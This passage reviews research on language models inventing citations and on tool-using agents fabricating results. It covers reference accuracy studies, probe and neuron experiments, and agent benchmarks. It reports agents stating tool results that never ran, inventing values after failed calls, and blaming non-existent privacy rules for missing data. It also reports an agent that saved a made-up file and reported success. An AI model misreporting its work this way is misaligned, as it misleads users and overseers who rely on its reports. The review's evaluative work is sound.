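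*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to give a reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate across all responses, but it answered only about half the time. A rate that counts abstentions as responses understates how often a model's answers are fabricated. If a model answers half of its requests and invents a reference in 10% of all requests, 20% of its answers contain an invented reference.

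ChatGPT-5 invented a much smaller share of its references in Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*. Five graders each asked the model 70 questions on orthopaedic surgery, with web search available, and collected 2,736 references. Only 7% were invented, but just 49% were correct in all seven details checked. The other 44% were near-misses, with at least one detail wrong. Many titles were cut short or blended from two similar papers. The graders did not record when the model searched the web, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from search and how much from the model's memory.

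### Well-known and obscure subjects

If models invent references because they lack knowledge, they should do so more often on subjects with less written about them. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this within one field in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, ordered here from most to least studied.

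| Disorder | References | Invented | Real, with errors | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 28% | 28% | 43% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |

The share of fully correct references fell at each step, as expected. Between depression and binge eating disorder, only inventions became more common, whereas between binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, nearly all of the increase in errors was in near-misses. The two failures may respond differently to missing knowledge, but six reviews are too few to tell. References within one review also depend on each other, so the 176 references provide less information than 176 independent tests would.

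Other evidence links accuracy to how often a paper appears in a model's training text. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites work by Niimi (2025) in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so each tenfold increase in citations brought a similar gain. In the *GhostCite* experiment, 28% of the references dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. The models had hardly any real papers from 2025 to recall because their training text included little or nothing published that year.

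### Which details go wrong

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) examined errors detail by detail in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They had nine open models write 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles and in lists of five, ten or fifteen. They compared each reference with OpenAlex, a public catalogue, and had GPT-5.4-mini search the web for the doubtful cases. Two experts checked a sample of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

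The table gives the percentage correct for five of the models, in lists of five. The venue is the journal or conference, and a DOI is a code that identifies one publication.

| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | "Total" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 39.8 | 54.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 19.2 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 38.9 | 27.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 15.5 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 6.8 |
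| Mistral Small 24B | 15.4 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 output | 19.8 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 38.6 | 23.8 | 4.0 |

Authors were the least accurate field in all nine models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how models encode bibliographic knowledge, but the length of author lists may explain part of it. If a list counts as correct only when every name is correct, a model that gets each name right 63% of the time will get a list of four names right only 16% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't say how many wrong names they allowed. Authors aren't always the least accurate field, since ChatGPT-5 got the authors wrong in 16% of its orthopaedic references and the title wrong in 31%.

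Oddly, Qwen2.5-32B got more DOIs right than titles. Chen and colleagues suggest that it memorised an unusual number of identifiers, but their checking procedure may also explain the result. When a reference had a DOI, they looked up the catalogue record for that DOI. If the DOI belonged to another paper, the check may have marked the DOI correct and the title and authors wrong, though the later web search may have caught some of these mismatches. GPT-4o produced such mismatches in the mental health reviews, where it gave DOIs for 33 of the works it invented, and 21 of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

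Citation style had no measurable effect on accuracy, but position in the list did. Accuracy was higher for the first two references, then dropped and levelled off. This could explain why longer lists were less accurate here, while Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between lists of 10, 20 and 30 references. In lists that long, most references come after the drop.

The base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B did about equally well in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but in Naboulsi's, fine-tuned models invented references far more often than base models. Fine-tuning may mainly change whether a model offers a reference, rather than how well it recalls one, which would explain both results. Chen and colleagues required every model to fill in a fixed form, so even the base version had to give references.

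### Whether references succeed or fail as a whole

The field scores raise the question of whether a model recalls a reference as a whole or assembles it from details that succeed or fail separately. If the five fields were independent, Qwen2.5-32B would get all of them right in this share of references:

0.160 × 0.458 × 0.430 × 0.398 × 0.549 = 0.0069, or about 0.7%

The reported total is 10.5%, fifteen times what it would be if errors in different fields were independent. Chen and colleagues never define "Total"; the closest term in their method is an overall verdict of "supported". The total is always below the score for the worst field, which is consistent with it meaning that every field was correct. On that reading, about two thirds of the references with the right authors were also right in everything else (10.5 ÷ 16.0), compared with the 4% expected under independence.

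Part of this is unavoidable, because an invented paper has no true authors or year, so its fields tend to be wrong together. Differences between topics could explain much of the rest. Suppose the model knew nothing about half of the topics. To come close to the reported averages, it would need to get 32% of authors, 92% of titles, 86% of years, 80% of venues and every DOI right in the other half. Even if the fields were independent within those topics, all five would be right in about 10% of references overall. Real topics probably don't divide this neatly, but title accuracy ranged from almost zero on some topics to over 90% on others.

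A better test is to look only at real works on a single topic. In GPT-4o's general review of depression, 34 of the references were to real works. GPT-4o gave the correct authors for 91% of them, the correct year for 85% and, where it gave a DOI, the correct DOI for 82%. If these errors were independent, all three details would be correct in 64% of the references, or about 22. Linardon and colleagues found that 26 were correct in all eight details they checked. Errors therefore fell on the same references more often than they would if they were independent, even within one topic and with fabricated references excluded, though the difference is only about four references.

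The ChatGPT-5 data show the same pattern on a larger scale, with a clear definition of "fully correct". If errors were independent, about 15% of references would be fully correct, but 49% were. Excluding invented references raises the prediction to at most 25%, still well below the actual 53%. However, this is weaker evidence about memory, because a successful web search could have supplied a complete reference, and Bernstein and colleagues noticed that a wrong journal often brought the wrong volume and pages with it.

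Correct details probably cluster by work more than differences between topics would explain. A model could be storing each reference as one unit, or it could be learning the authors, title and year separately and getting them all right for famous papers because all three appear often in training text. Comparing papers with similar citation counts would help distinguish these explanations.

### Probes trained on one field and tested on another

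Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that errors in different fields have different representations inside the model. They fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B, with tags around each field, and recorded the activations at each field's tokens. For each field, they trained a probe to distinguish correct entries from wrong ones and tested it on topics that weren't in its training data.

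The probes worked well on their own fields, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.92. On other fields, they scored between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that each field has its own error signal.

A simpler explanation is that the probes were applied to different kinds of token, digits for years and names for author lists. A probe could detect many wrong years just by learning that recent ones are usually wrong, as the *GhostCite* dates suggest, but that rule doesn't help with names. The results by layer support this explanation. The year probe did best at layer 2 of 64, where the activations still largely reflect the token itself, and got worse in later layers. The author probe improved in the middle layers, though it had scored at least 0.89 in every earlier layer.

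Unlike Kazei, Chen and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text-only classifier. Their probes also read fields that the model had already written, so they can't show whether the model was heading for an error before it wrote those fields.

The separation was weaker in Mistral Small, the only other model they examined, where probes carried over noticeably better from one field to another. A fairer test would read the activations at one shared position, such as the end of the reference, and check whether the signals for a wrong title and a wrong year still differ.

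### Suppressing and amplifying neurons

Chen and colleagues also searched nearly 1.8 million neurons for those whose activity predicted errors in a given field. They kept between 30 (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles) per field. They multiplied these neurons' activations by zero to suppress them or by four to amplify them while the model wrote about 100 references per setting. The table shows each field's accuracy when they changed that field's neurons or, for comparison, random neurons.

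| Field | No change | Own neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed | Own neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Suppression improved titles and authors by more than 6 points each, but years and venues got worse. With only about 100 references per setting, the gain in titles is little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

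Amplification had larger effects, but they extended beyond the intended field. Amplifying the title neurons reduced author accuracy to zero and left accuracy in the other three fields at about 11% or less. The title comes first in each reference, so if it is wrong, there may be no real paper for the later fields to match. General damage to the model's recall would produce the same pattern. The model had not broken down completely, since its output nearly always kept the required format, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether amplifying random neurons did similar harm.

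Some of the other results are also evidence against separate mechanisms. Suppressing the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%, while suppressing the year neurons lowered it. The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from DOIs. Amplifying the DOI neurons lowered DOI accuracy by about 16 points but improved every other field by 4 to 11 points.

The comparison with random suppression gave p = 0.062, which Chen and colleagues describe as narrowly missing the usual threshold of 0.05. The test used one number per field and excluded venue because it was tied. With four fields left, the smallest possible p-value was 1/2⁴, or 0.0625, so even a perfect result would have missed the threshold. Much of the apparent advantage also came from harm done by the random suppression, which accounts for 16.4 of the 22.9 points separating the two conditions on titles. That much harm is surprising from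 so few neurons and suggests that these measurements are noisy.

The H-Neurons that Gao and colleagues found gave a more general signal, which carried over from trivia to made-up things. The two findings may be compatible, because H-Neurons seem to affect whether a model tries to answer, and Qwen2.5-32B had to answer here. A general tendency to answer could exist alongside separate recall of each detail. Scaling the H-Neurons in a model that is allowed to decline a request for references could test this.

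### Asking repeatedly who wrote a paper

The doctor could test the Larsen paper by opening several new conversations and asking in each who wrote it, without looking inside the model or even consulting a catalogue. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this on 1,000 computer science titles from each of six models. They judged whether each work existed by searching the web for its exact title, and by that measure GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles.

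They compared two ways of questioning the model:

- The direct question asked whether the work existed. They put it ten times and took the share of yes answers as the score.
- The indirect question asked who the authors were. They put it three times in separate sessions and had the model estimate how far the lists of names overlapped.

Suppose the doctor's assistant named Larsen twice and Okafor once. Of the three pairs of answers, one would agree completely and two would not agree at all, so the average overlap would be 33%. If a paper is real and the model has learned who wrote it, the overlap should be close to 100%.

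For GPT-4, the indirect question and the best direct question worked about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.887. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining direct and indirect questions worked best, but neither kind worked well on the smallest Llama 2 model.

The main weakness was with inventions that resembled real works. GPT-4 made up a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real "Introduction to Operations Research". Many other invented titles combined parts of existing ones, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a title that only extends a real one doesn't fit neatly into either category. Whether such a title counts as an invention or a near-miss depends largely on how much the wording changed.

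The check can also reject real papers, because a model may generate a real title but the wrong authors. This would be a serious problem for the models that Chen and colleagues tested, which rarely got the authors right.

*GhostCite* provides further evidence that invented references vary when a request is repeated. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests to GPT-5, its invented references contained on average 96 different titles per 100, compared with about 49 per 100 for references to real works. Yet when the same 13 models were shown 100 entries from published papers, half of them invalid, they judged 38% correctly on average, which is worse than chance. This result doesn't contradict the success of repeated questioning, because the entries came from people's papers rather than from the model itself, and each model judged each entry only once.

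Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in how models generate text, since models seem to hold enough information to identify many of the references they invent. This is encouraging for attempts to teach models to abstain, although a model may not detect an invented reference while writing it. Inconsistent answers about who wrote a paper show that the model can't recall the authors, but it may detect this only when asked.

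### How the request affects the error

A request can make an error more likely by ruling out the papers that a model knows. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 research questions under five sets of instructions, without access to search or documents. Software looked for each reference in two catalogues. The table shows how often it found a match.

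| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38% | 24% | 9% | 7% |
| Five references from a given range of years | 12% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| A survey of several approaches, with eight references | 48% | 20% | 2% | 4% |

The models almost always gave dates within the requested range of years, but most of the works they cited couldn't be found. All the ranges ended in 2025, so this instruction also pushed the models towards the papers they were least likely to know. An equally narrow range in the 1990s might have done much less harm.

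Claude Sonnet's results improved on the survey request, even though that task required more references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had enough real papers on each subject to draw on. Qwen had few and did worse.

These percentages don't directly measure how many references were invented, because the software left 36% to 61% of references unresolved. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of the unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were invented and 4 were real. They couldn't determine whether the other 15 were real.

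The citation requirements in a request can also change the kind of falsehood a model produces. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, collected 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Strict citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while unconstrained requests more often produced unsupported claims.

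This gives some support to the one-failure view. A model that lacks evidence for a statement may still write it, and add an invented source only when asked for one. A low rate of invented references could then just mean that the falsehoods appear in the prose instead. But 36 documents from four systems is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't follow individual claims from one request to the other. To show that one gap in knowledge produces both errors, an experiment would have to ask for the same claim with and without a source.

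### Real documents attached to the wrong claims

A model can also cite a real document that doesn't support what it has written. Most of the experiments above would not detect this, so Bernstein and colleagues treat their 49% as an upper limit on the share of reliable citations. Giving the model documents doesn't remove the problem, because it still has to match them to statements.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, traced that decision in Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the document to produce it. If a model recalls a drug's dose from memory and then cites a supplied paper that happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

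The researchers gave the model a short document and a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?". The document either contained the answer or was an unrelated sentence of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory. They then measured whether, right after the answer, the model was more likely to open a citation bracket or end the sentence. Finally, they copied activations from a run with one kind of document into a run with the other to see which activations changed these probabilities.

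The process they describe has three stages:

1. In the earliest layers, the model marks "Uganda" in the question as a name that has already appeared in the document.
2. Attention heads and feedforward blocks in the middle layers pass this information on. Disrupting a single head could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single component could restore most of it.
3. Later layers combine the signals at the end of the answer and raise the probability of a citation bracket.

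The question was worded identically in both runs, yet changing the activation at "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, and that separate processes may determine whether it cites and what it answers.

A similar process could lead the doctor's assistant to write "40 mg" and cite the real trial report because the report and the question mention the same drug, even though the report gives the dose as 45 mg. The citation would make the slightly wrong dose look as if it had been checked.

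The experiment doesn't establish that this happens, because its relevant documents contained the answer as well as the name of the question's subject. Testing the model with a document that names Uganda but omits its capital, or gives the wrong city, would show whether a matching name is enough. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

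Their interventions show that a model's citations can change with little effect on its answers. Amplifying the components that favour citation by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on accuracy. Weakening the components that citation depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. On harder questions that required several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%.

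## Controlled tests of agents that report tool results

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, reading what comes back and choosing its next step. Researchers can test agents more strictly than models that answer from memory, because they control what the tools return and can compare it with the final report. Their experiments cover four events, any of which could put a false number in the doctor's report. (An argument is a value that the model writes into a call, such as a trial number.)

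| Event | In the doctor's case | Kind of falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls a tool or record that doesn't exist | It looks up a trial number that it made up | An invention in the call, which may lead to a false statement later |
| The model reports a result although no call ran | It gives 312 participants without querying the registry | Invented tool result |
| A call returns nothing usable, and the model gives a value anyway | The registry returns an empty record, and the model gives 312 | Invented tool result |
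| The model accurately reports data that it fetched with a wrong argument | It looks up a similar trial and gives that trial's 312 participants | Near-miss that the model passes along |

In the last row, the registry returned the number, and the only false claim is that the number belongs to the doctor's trial. The finished report would look the same in all four cases, but a reader could tell them apart from a log of the tool calls.

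Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to 2025. The newest paper, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, dates from November 2026, but its agents ran on two Llama 3.1 models, Claude Haiku 4.5, and DeepSeek-V4. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, only graded the answers. The percentages below are therefore better evidence of what triggers these errors than of how often the best current models make them.

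### Records that don't exist

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, Siemens, 2026) describes a case from a simulated factory. A user asked an agent about defects at the bonding station, which the database listed as S4. The agent searched for "BOND-1" and got zero rows. It took this to mean "no failures recorded" and praised the station's quality, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

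Chethan asked Qwen3-32B 72 everyday questions about six simulated sites. The model made up the identifier in 31 of them (43%). The invented identifiers were plausible, such as TABLET-PRESS-1 for a compression station in a drug factory. Chethan writes that 27 of the 31 led to empty results that the agent misread as no data or no problems. However, the paper's table lists those 27 empty results separately from the 31 inventions, so the share of inventions that led to this misreading is uncertain.

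When the tool accepted only identifiers from a list the model could see, the model made up none. The design practically guaranteed this result, and Chethan acknowledges that a plain list would probably have prevented most of the errors without the rest of the system.

This failure starts with missing knowledge, since the model could no more work out that the bonding station was S4 than it could a stranger's birthday. It guessed instead of asking, much as the theory of Kalai and colleagues would predict. But the guess went into a query that the user would not normally read, and the final answer contained no made-up name that might have revealed it.

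### Results reported without a call

An agent can also report a tool result when no tool has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted such reports from 13 models with simulated tools, such as a weather service and a patient database. They appeared in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These are minimum figures, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

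The table shows the judge's counts for six of the models, with 200 runs each.

| Model | Runs without a call | Of these, runs with an invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 | 131 (69%) |
| Hermes 3 8B | 126 | 97 (77%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 | 29 (24%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 | 52 (67%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 | 28 (93%) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2 | 1 (50%) |

GPT-4o-mini often failed to complete a tool call, but it usually didn't claim a result when that happened. GPT-4.1-mini nearly always made the call, but when it didn't, it almost always invented the result.

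Gurram's harness caused much of the problem because it let the model keep writing after a call instead of running the call first. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model received no tool output, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same piece of text. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the call.

The model still invented the result, since it stated a temperature before any tool could have returned one. But a harness that stopped the model after each call would have given it real data to report. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in the test harness and in 93.5% under native function calling, an interface with a dedicated format for calls. If it invented results in the same share of no-call runs under native function calling, its overall rate of invented results would fall from 26% to about 4%. Gurram therefore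 treats the rates as properties of models in the test harness, not of models in general.

Using simulated tools probably made less difference. In a small trial with other tasks, four OpenAI models invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Tests that check only the final answer can miss fabricated tool results. A simple text comparison scored Gemini 2.0 Flash at 63.4% correct because its answers mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked which tools had run and what they had returned, the same 306 runs scored 5.6%.

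Newer models also skip calls. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool. Grok 4.3 skipped the fewest calls, at 11.8%, while GPT-5.4 Mini skipped 14.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 skipped 15.6%. These rates include answers given from memory, so they don't measure how often the models pretended to have used a tool. GLM-4-9B, a small model, clearly pretended in some cases, since it executed no calls on these questions but sometimes attributed plausible values to a named tool.

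Rates of fabrication can differ greatly between models from one company, so an older model's rate is a poor guide to its successor's. Anthropic tested its models on 500 prompts that required a tool they didn't have, such as one for running code. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Opus 4.5 invented nothing in 35.1% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 26.0%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 84.8%. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports 89.5% for Opus 4.7. The scores don't show what caused the improvement.

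### Calls that return nothing usable

Sethi and colleagues built their benchmark around the problem of the empty record. It has 1,024 questions about 16 fictional systems, including banking, flights and medical results. The model has to call a tool, which always fails in one of eight ways. Suppose a user asks for an account balance, and the tool reports success but returns the garbled value "#Zx!!". A second model then gives the response one of four labels:

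| Label | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the balance and gives the real reason | The account service returned an unreadable value |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the balance and gives a false reason | The assistant isn't able to access account balances |
| Hedged answer | Gives a value with a warning | The balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted |
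| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is #Zx!! |

Sethi and colleagues count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. Their main results cover the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was meant to provide. With an instruction to base the answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

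| What the tool returned | Dishonest, with the instruction | Dishonest, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success, but a redacted value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Success, but a corrupted value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Success, but out-of-date information | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Success, but without the needed field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Success, but an empty result | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Success, but cut off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |
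| Server error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The 45.3% includes responses that merely repeated a placeholder, which Sethi and colleagues don't report separately from invented values, so it doesn't show how often the model made up a value. Someone who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to mistake that for an amount. The doctor's case is closest to the empty result, where seven of 86 responses (8.1%) counted as fabrication. In some of those seven, the model may have treated the missing value as zero or "none" rather than inventing a number like 312.

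Definitions matter even more in *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026), a similar test of four older models, including GPT-4o. It classifies 56.6% of responses as fabrication, including one that reported no profile data for a user after a failed lookup. Singh counts such a response because it presents a technical fault as a finding. The concern is fair, since "the registry returned nothing" and "the registry has no such trial" are different claims, but this error is much milder than inventing a participant count.

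Singh also examined false excuses. When the instructions did not mention privacy, one of 396 responses blamed a non-existent rule for the missing data. After Singh added standard wording about protecting privacy and security, 15 of 380 did, including nine responses to requests for medical records. The new wording gave the models a plausible excuse, though it did not forbid those lookups.

The split between reported and unreported failures is less clean in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* than in Sethi's results. The study used real files and databases, and its tasks had several steps and an alternative route to the answer. Its four agents gave wrong or unsupported values in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned partial data, and in 15.3% when the system denied permission to read a file. An agent that continues after a clear error has more chances to go wrong than one that only has to report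 it.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a clear denial. Returning a denial instead of partial data lowered the rate from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 37% to 33% for Llama 3.1 8B, so a clear error message does not prevent false answers in every model.

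Many of the false answers based on partial data were not inventions in the sense used here. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The paper counts this as fabrication, but the agent had correctly added up the rows it received. Cut-off results caused so little trouble in Sethi's test partly because the cut removed the requested value and left a visible gap, whereas an agent can still calculate a total from half a sales table.

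When a tool returns a complete and usable answer, models rarely add invented details. Soni's tools returned values that contradicted what a model would probably remember, yet only 0.13% to 2.42% of responses after a call contained invented details. Models ignored the returned value more often, at rates of 0.7% to 5.5% for most models and 30.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models and found that disturbing a tool's output reduced success more than disturbing its description, the user's request or the running environment.

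An agent may also produce false evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that failed to download a file, saved a file with made-up contents instead, and reported success. The report would appear correct to a user who checked only whether the file existed.

### Giving the model a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% by adding one instruction. Under this instruction, the model must write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before its answer. It must choose FAILED if the tool returned nothing usable, for example an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse.

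They attribute this to the named failure state, which gives the model an approved alternative to answering. They compared the status line with two other changes that told the model to check the tool's output but named no failure state. Adding a check lowered the rate to 6.54%, and replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with a check lowered it to 4.51%. The status line worked better even though the instruction to rely on the tool stayed in place, so that instruction alone can't be the cause. None of the nine frameworks for building agents they examined told the model what to do when a tool fails.

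This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The status-line instruction also lists the kinds of bad result to look for, and the list closely matches the failures in the test. The model also writes its verdict before the answer, and an invented balance is less likely to follow the word FAILED. Leaving out the list, or putting the status line after the answer, would help separate these effects.

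The tools in this benchmark never returned a usable value, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. The benefit was also smaller with the standard instructions of existing frameworks, where dishonest responses fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's instructions and from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's.

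The study has other limits. Most of its results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from the same family, which could make its labels too lenient. One person checked a sample of only 30 labels. The tools were simulated and returned the same failure each time the model retried. Three other models, tested under fewer conditions, showed the same general pattern. The instruction to rely on the tool raised their fabrication rates by 6 to 17 percentage points, and an instruction to verify the result lowered them.

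### Accurate reports of the wrong record

Gurram also tested what happens when a tool works but looks up the wrong thing. The harness intercepted the first call in a run and changed one argument to a wrong but valid one, for example by replacing London with Manchester or shifting a date by 180 days. The tool then returned normal data for the wrong city or date. Seven models did the same tasks with and without the change, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs.

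One wrong argument raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and had no malformed calls, the share rose more, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's share hardly changed, but only because it ran so few calls that there was little to alter. This kind of test can therefore make a model that invents its results look robust.

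The harness also caused part of the high error rate without any change, because it didn't show the models what arguments each tool expected. When Gurram added this information in a rerun, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

In 286 pairs, the altered argument turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument and usually reported values that the correct data did not support. Only 27 ended with an invented result. A wrong argument therefore mostly led agents to report data about the wrong thing.

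Gurram changed the argument after the model had written its call, so the model's own text still named London and only the returned data could reveal the switch. In ordinary use, the model would have written the wrong city itself. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary use by adding a faulty step to the agent's history and letting the agent continue.

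In a test by Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B recovered almost completely from choosing the wrong tool, but its task completion fell by 13 points after a wrong argument value. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 13.6 points, so size made little difference. They conclude that agents tend to trust whatever a mistaken call returns. A wrong tool often returns obviously unsuitable data, but a weather request for the wrong city still returns an ordinary report.

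GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points in the same test, but completion scores may understate the damage. In Gurram's experiment, three judge models compared each answer with a description of the task, and by their majority vote the share of wrong answers rose by only 2.5 points. When the answers were checked against the correct tool data, the rise was 22 points. The doctor would have the same difficulty with a participant count from a similar trial, because the number and its source would both be real.

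### Training models to reason

Developers increasingly train models to write out their reasoning before they act. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes models more likely to invent tools. They gave the model no tools and asked for information that only a particular tool could supply. When asked to look up a restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used the tool and answered "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

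They then trained two copies of this model on the same tool-use tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. Only one copy had to reason before each tool call.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failure rate when no tool existed | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 0.45 |

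Yin and colleagues link the increase mainly to the reasoning step, because the two training runs were otherwise the same. Training on mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also raised the failure rate.

But the copy that reasoned also improved far more at the tasks. The reasoning step may have mattered because it made the training more effective, and that training rewarded solving tasks that the available tools could solve but gave no practice in declining. Mathematics training also rewards answers, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. A better test would include unsolvable tasks and reward the model for recognising them.

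The increase was much smaller in larger models. The failure rate rose from 1.0% to 4.4% between the standard and reasoning versions of Kimi K2, and from 10.8% to 17.6% between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised it from 5.1% to 8.8%, or about 11 more failures in 296 questions. The judge also counted any direct answer as a failure, even if the model didn't mention a tool, so some of these failures may not involve invented tools.

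*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports an apparently opposite effect. When the researchers removed the reasoning step from their four agents, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With partial data, false answers rose from 38% to 52%.

The two results may be compatible because they concern different situations. Reasoning could make an agent more likely to produce an answer when it has no suitable tool, and also help it detect that the data it received are incomplete. The studies also used different models and changed different things, since Yin and colleagues mostly compared training methods. Testing the same models with reasoning on and off, both with missing tools and with bad data, would show whether both effects are real.

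### Missing knowledge or an unnoticed gap

Apart from the made-up identifiers, few of these errors are failures of knowledge in the usual sense. To report an empty record truthfully, an agent has to notice that the value is missing and say so instead of supplying one.

An experiment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* helps distinguish failing to notice a problem with the data from noticing it but not reporting it. The researchers told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value. This instruction reduced false answers from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission to read a file, but not when the data were partial (38% without the instruction, 40% with it). This is what one would expect if the agents noticed the denials but didn't always report them, and didn't notice that the partial data were incomplete.

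In Sethi's study, the instruction to include a status line corrected 92 responses, even though it added no information about any particular lookup. This suggests that models can often recognise a bad result when they have to give a verdict. These errors resemble errors despite knowledge, in that the same model gives a truthful response under different instructions, but here the relevant fact was in the prompt rather than in the weights. Some of the improvement may have come from the instruction's explanation of what counts as a failure.

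Evidence from models' internal activations is still weak. Yin and colleagues trained probes to distinguish correct responses from invented ones using a reasoning model's activations. The best probes beat chance by just over 14 percentage points. This shows that the activations differ somewhat between the two kinds of response, but not whether they represent the fact that the tool was missing.

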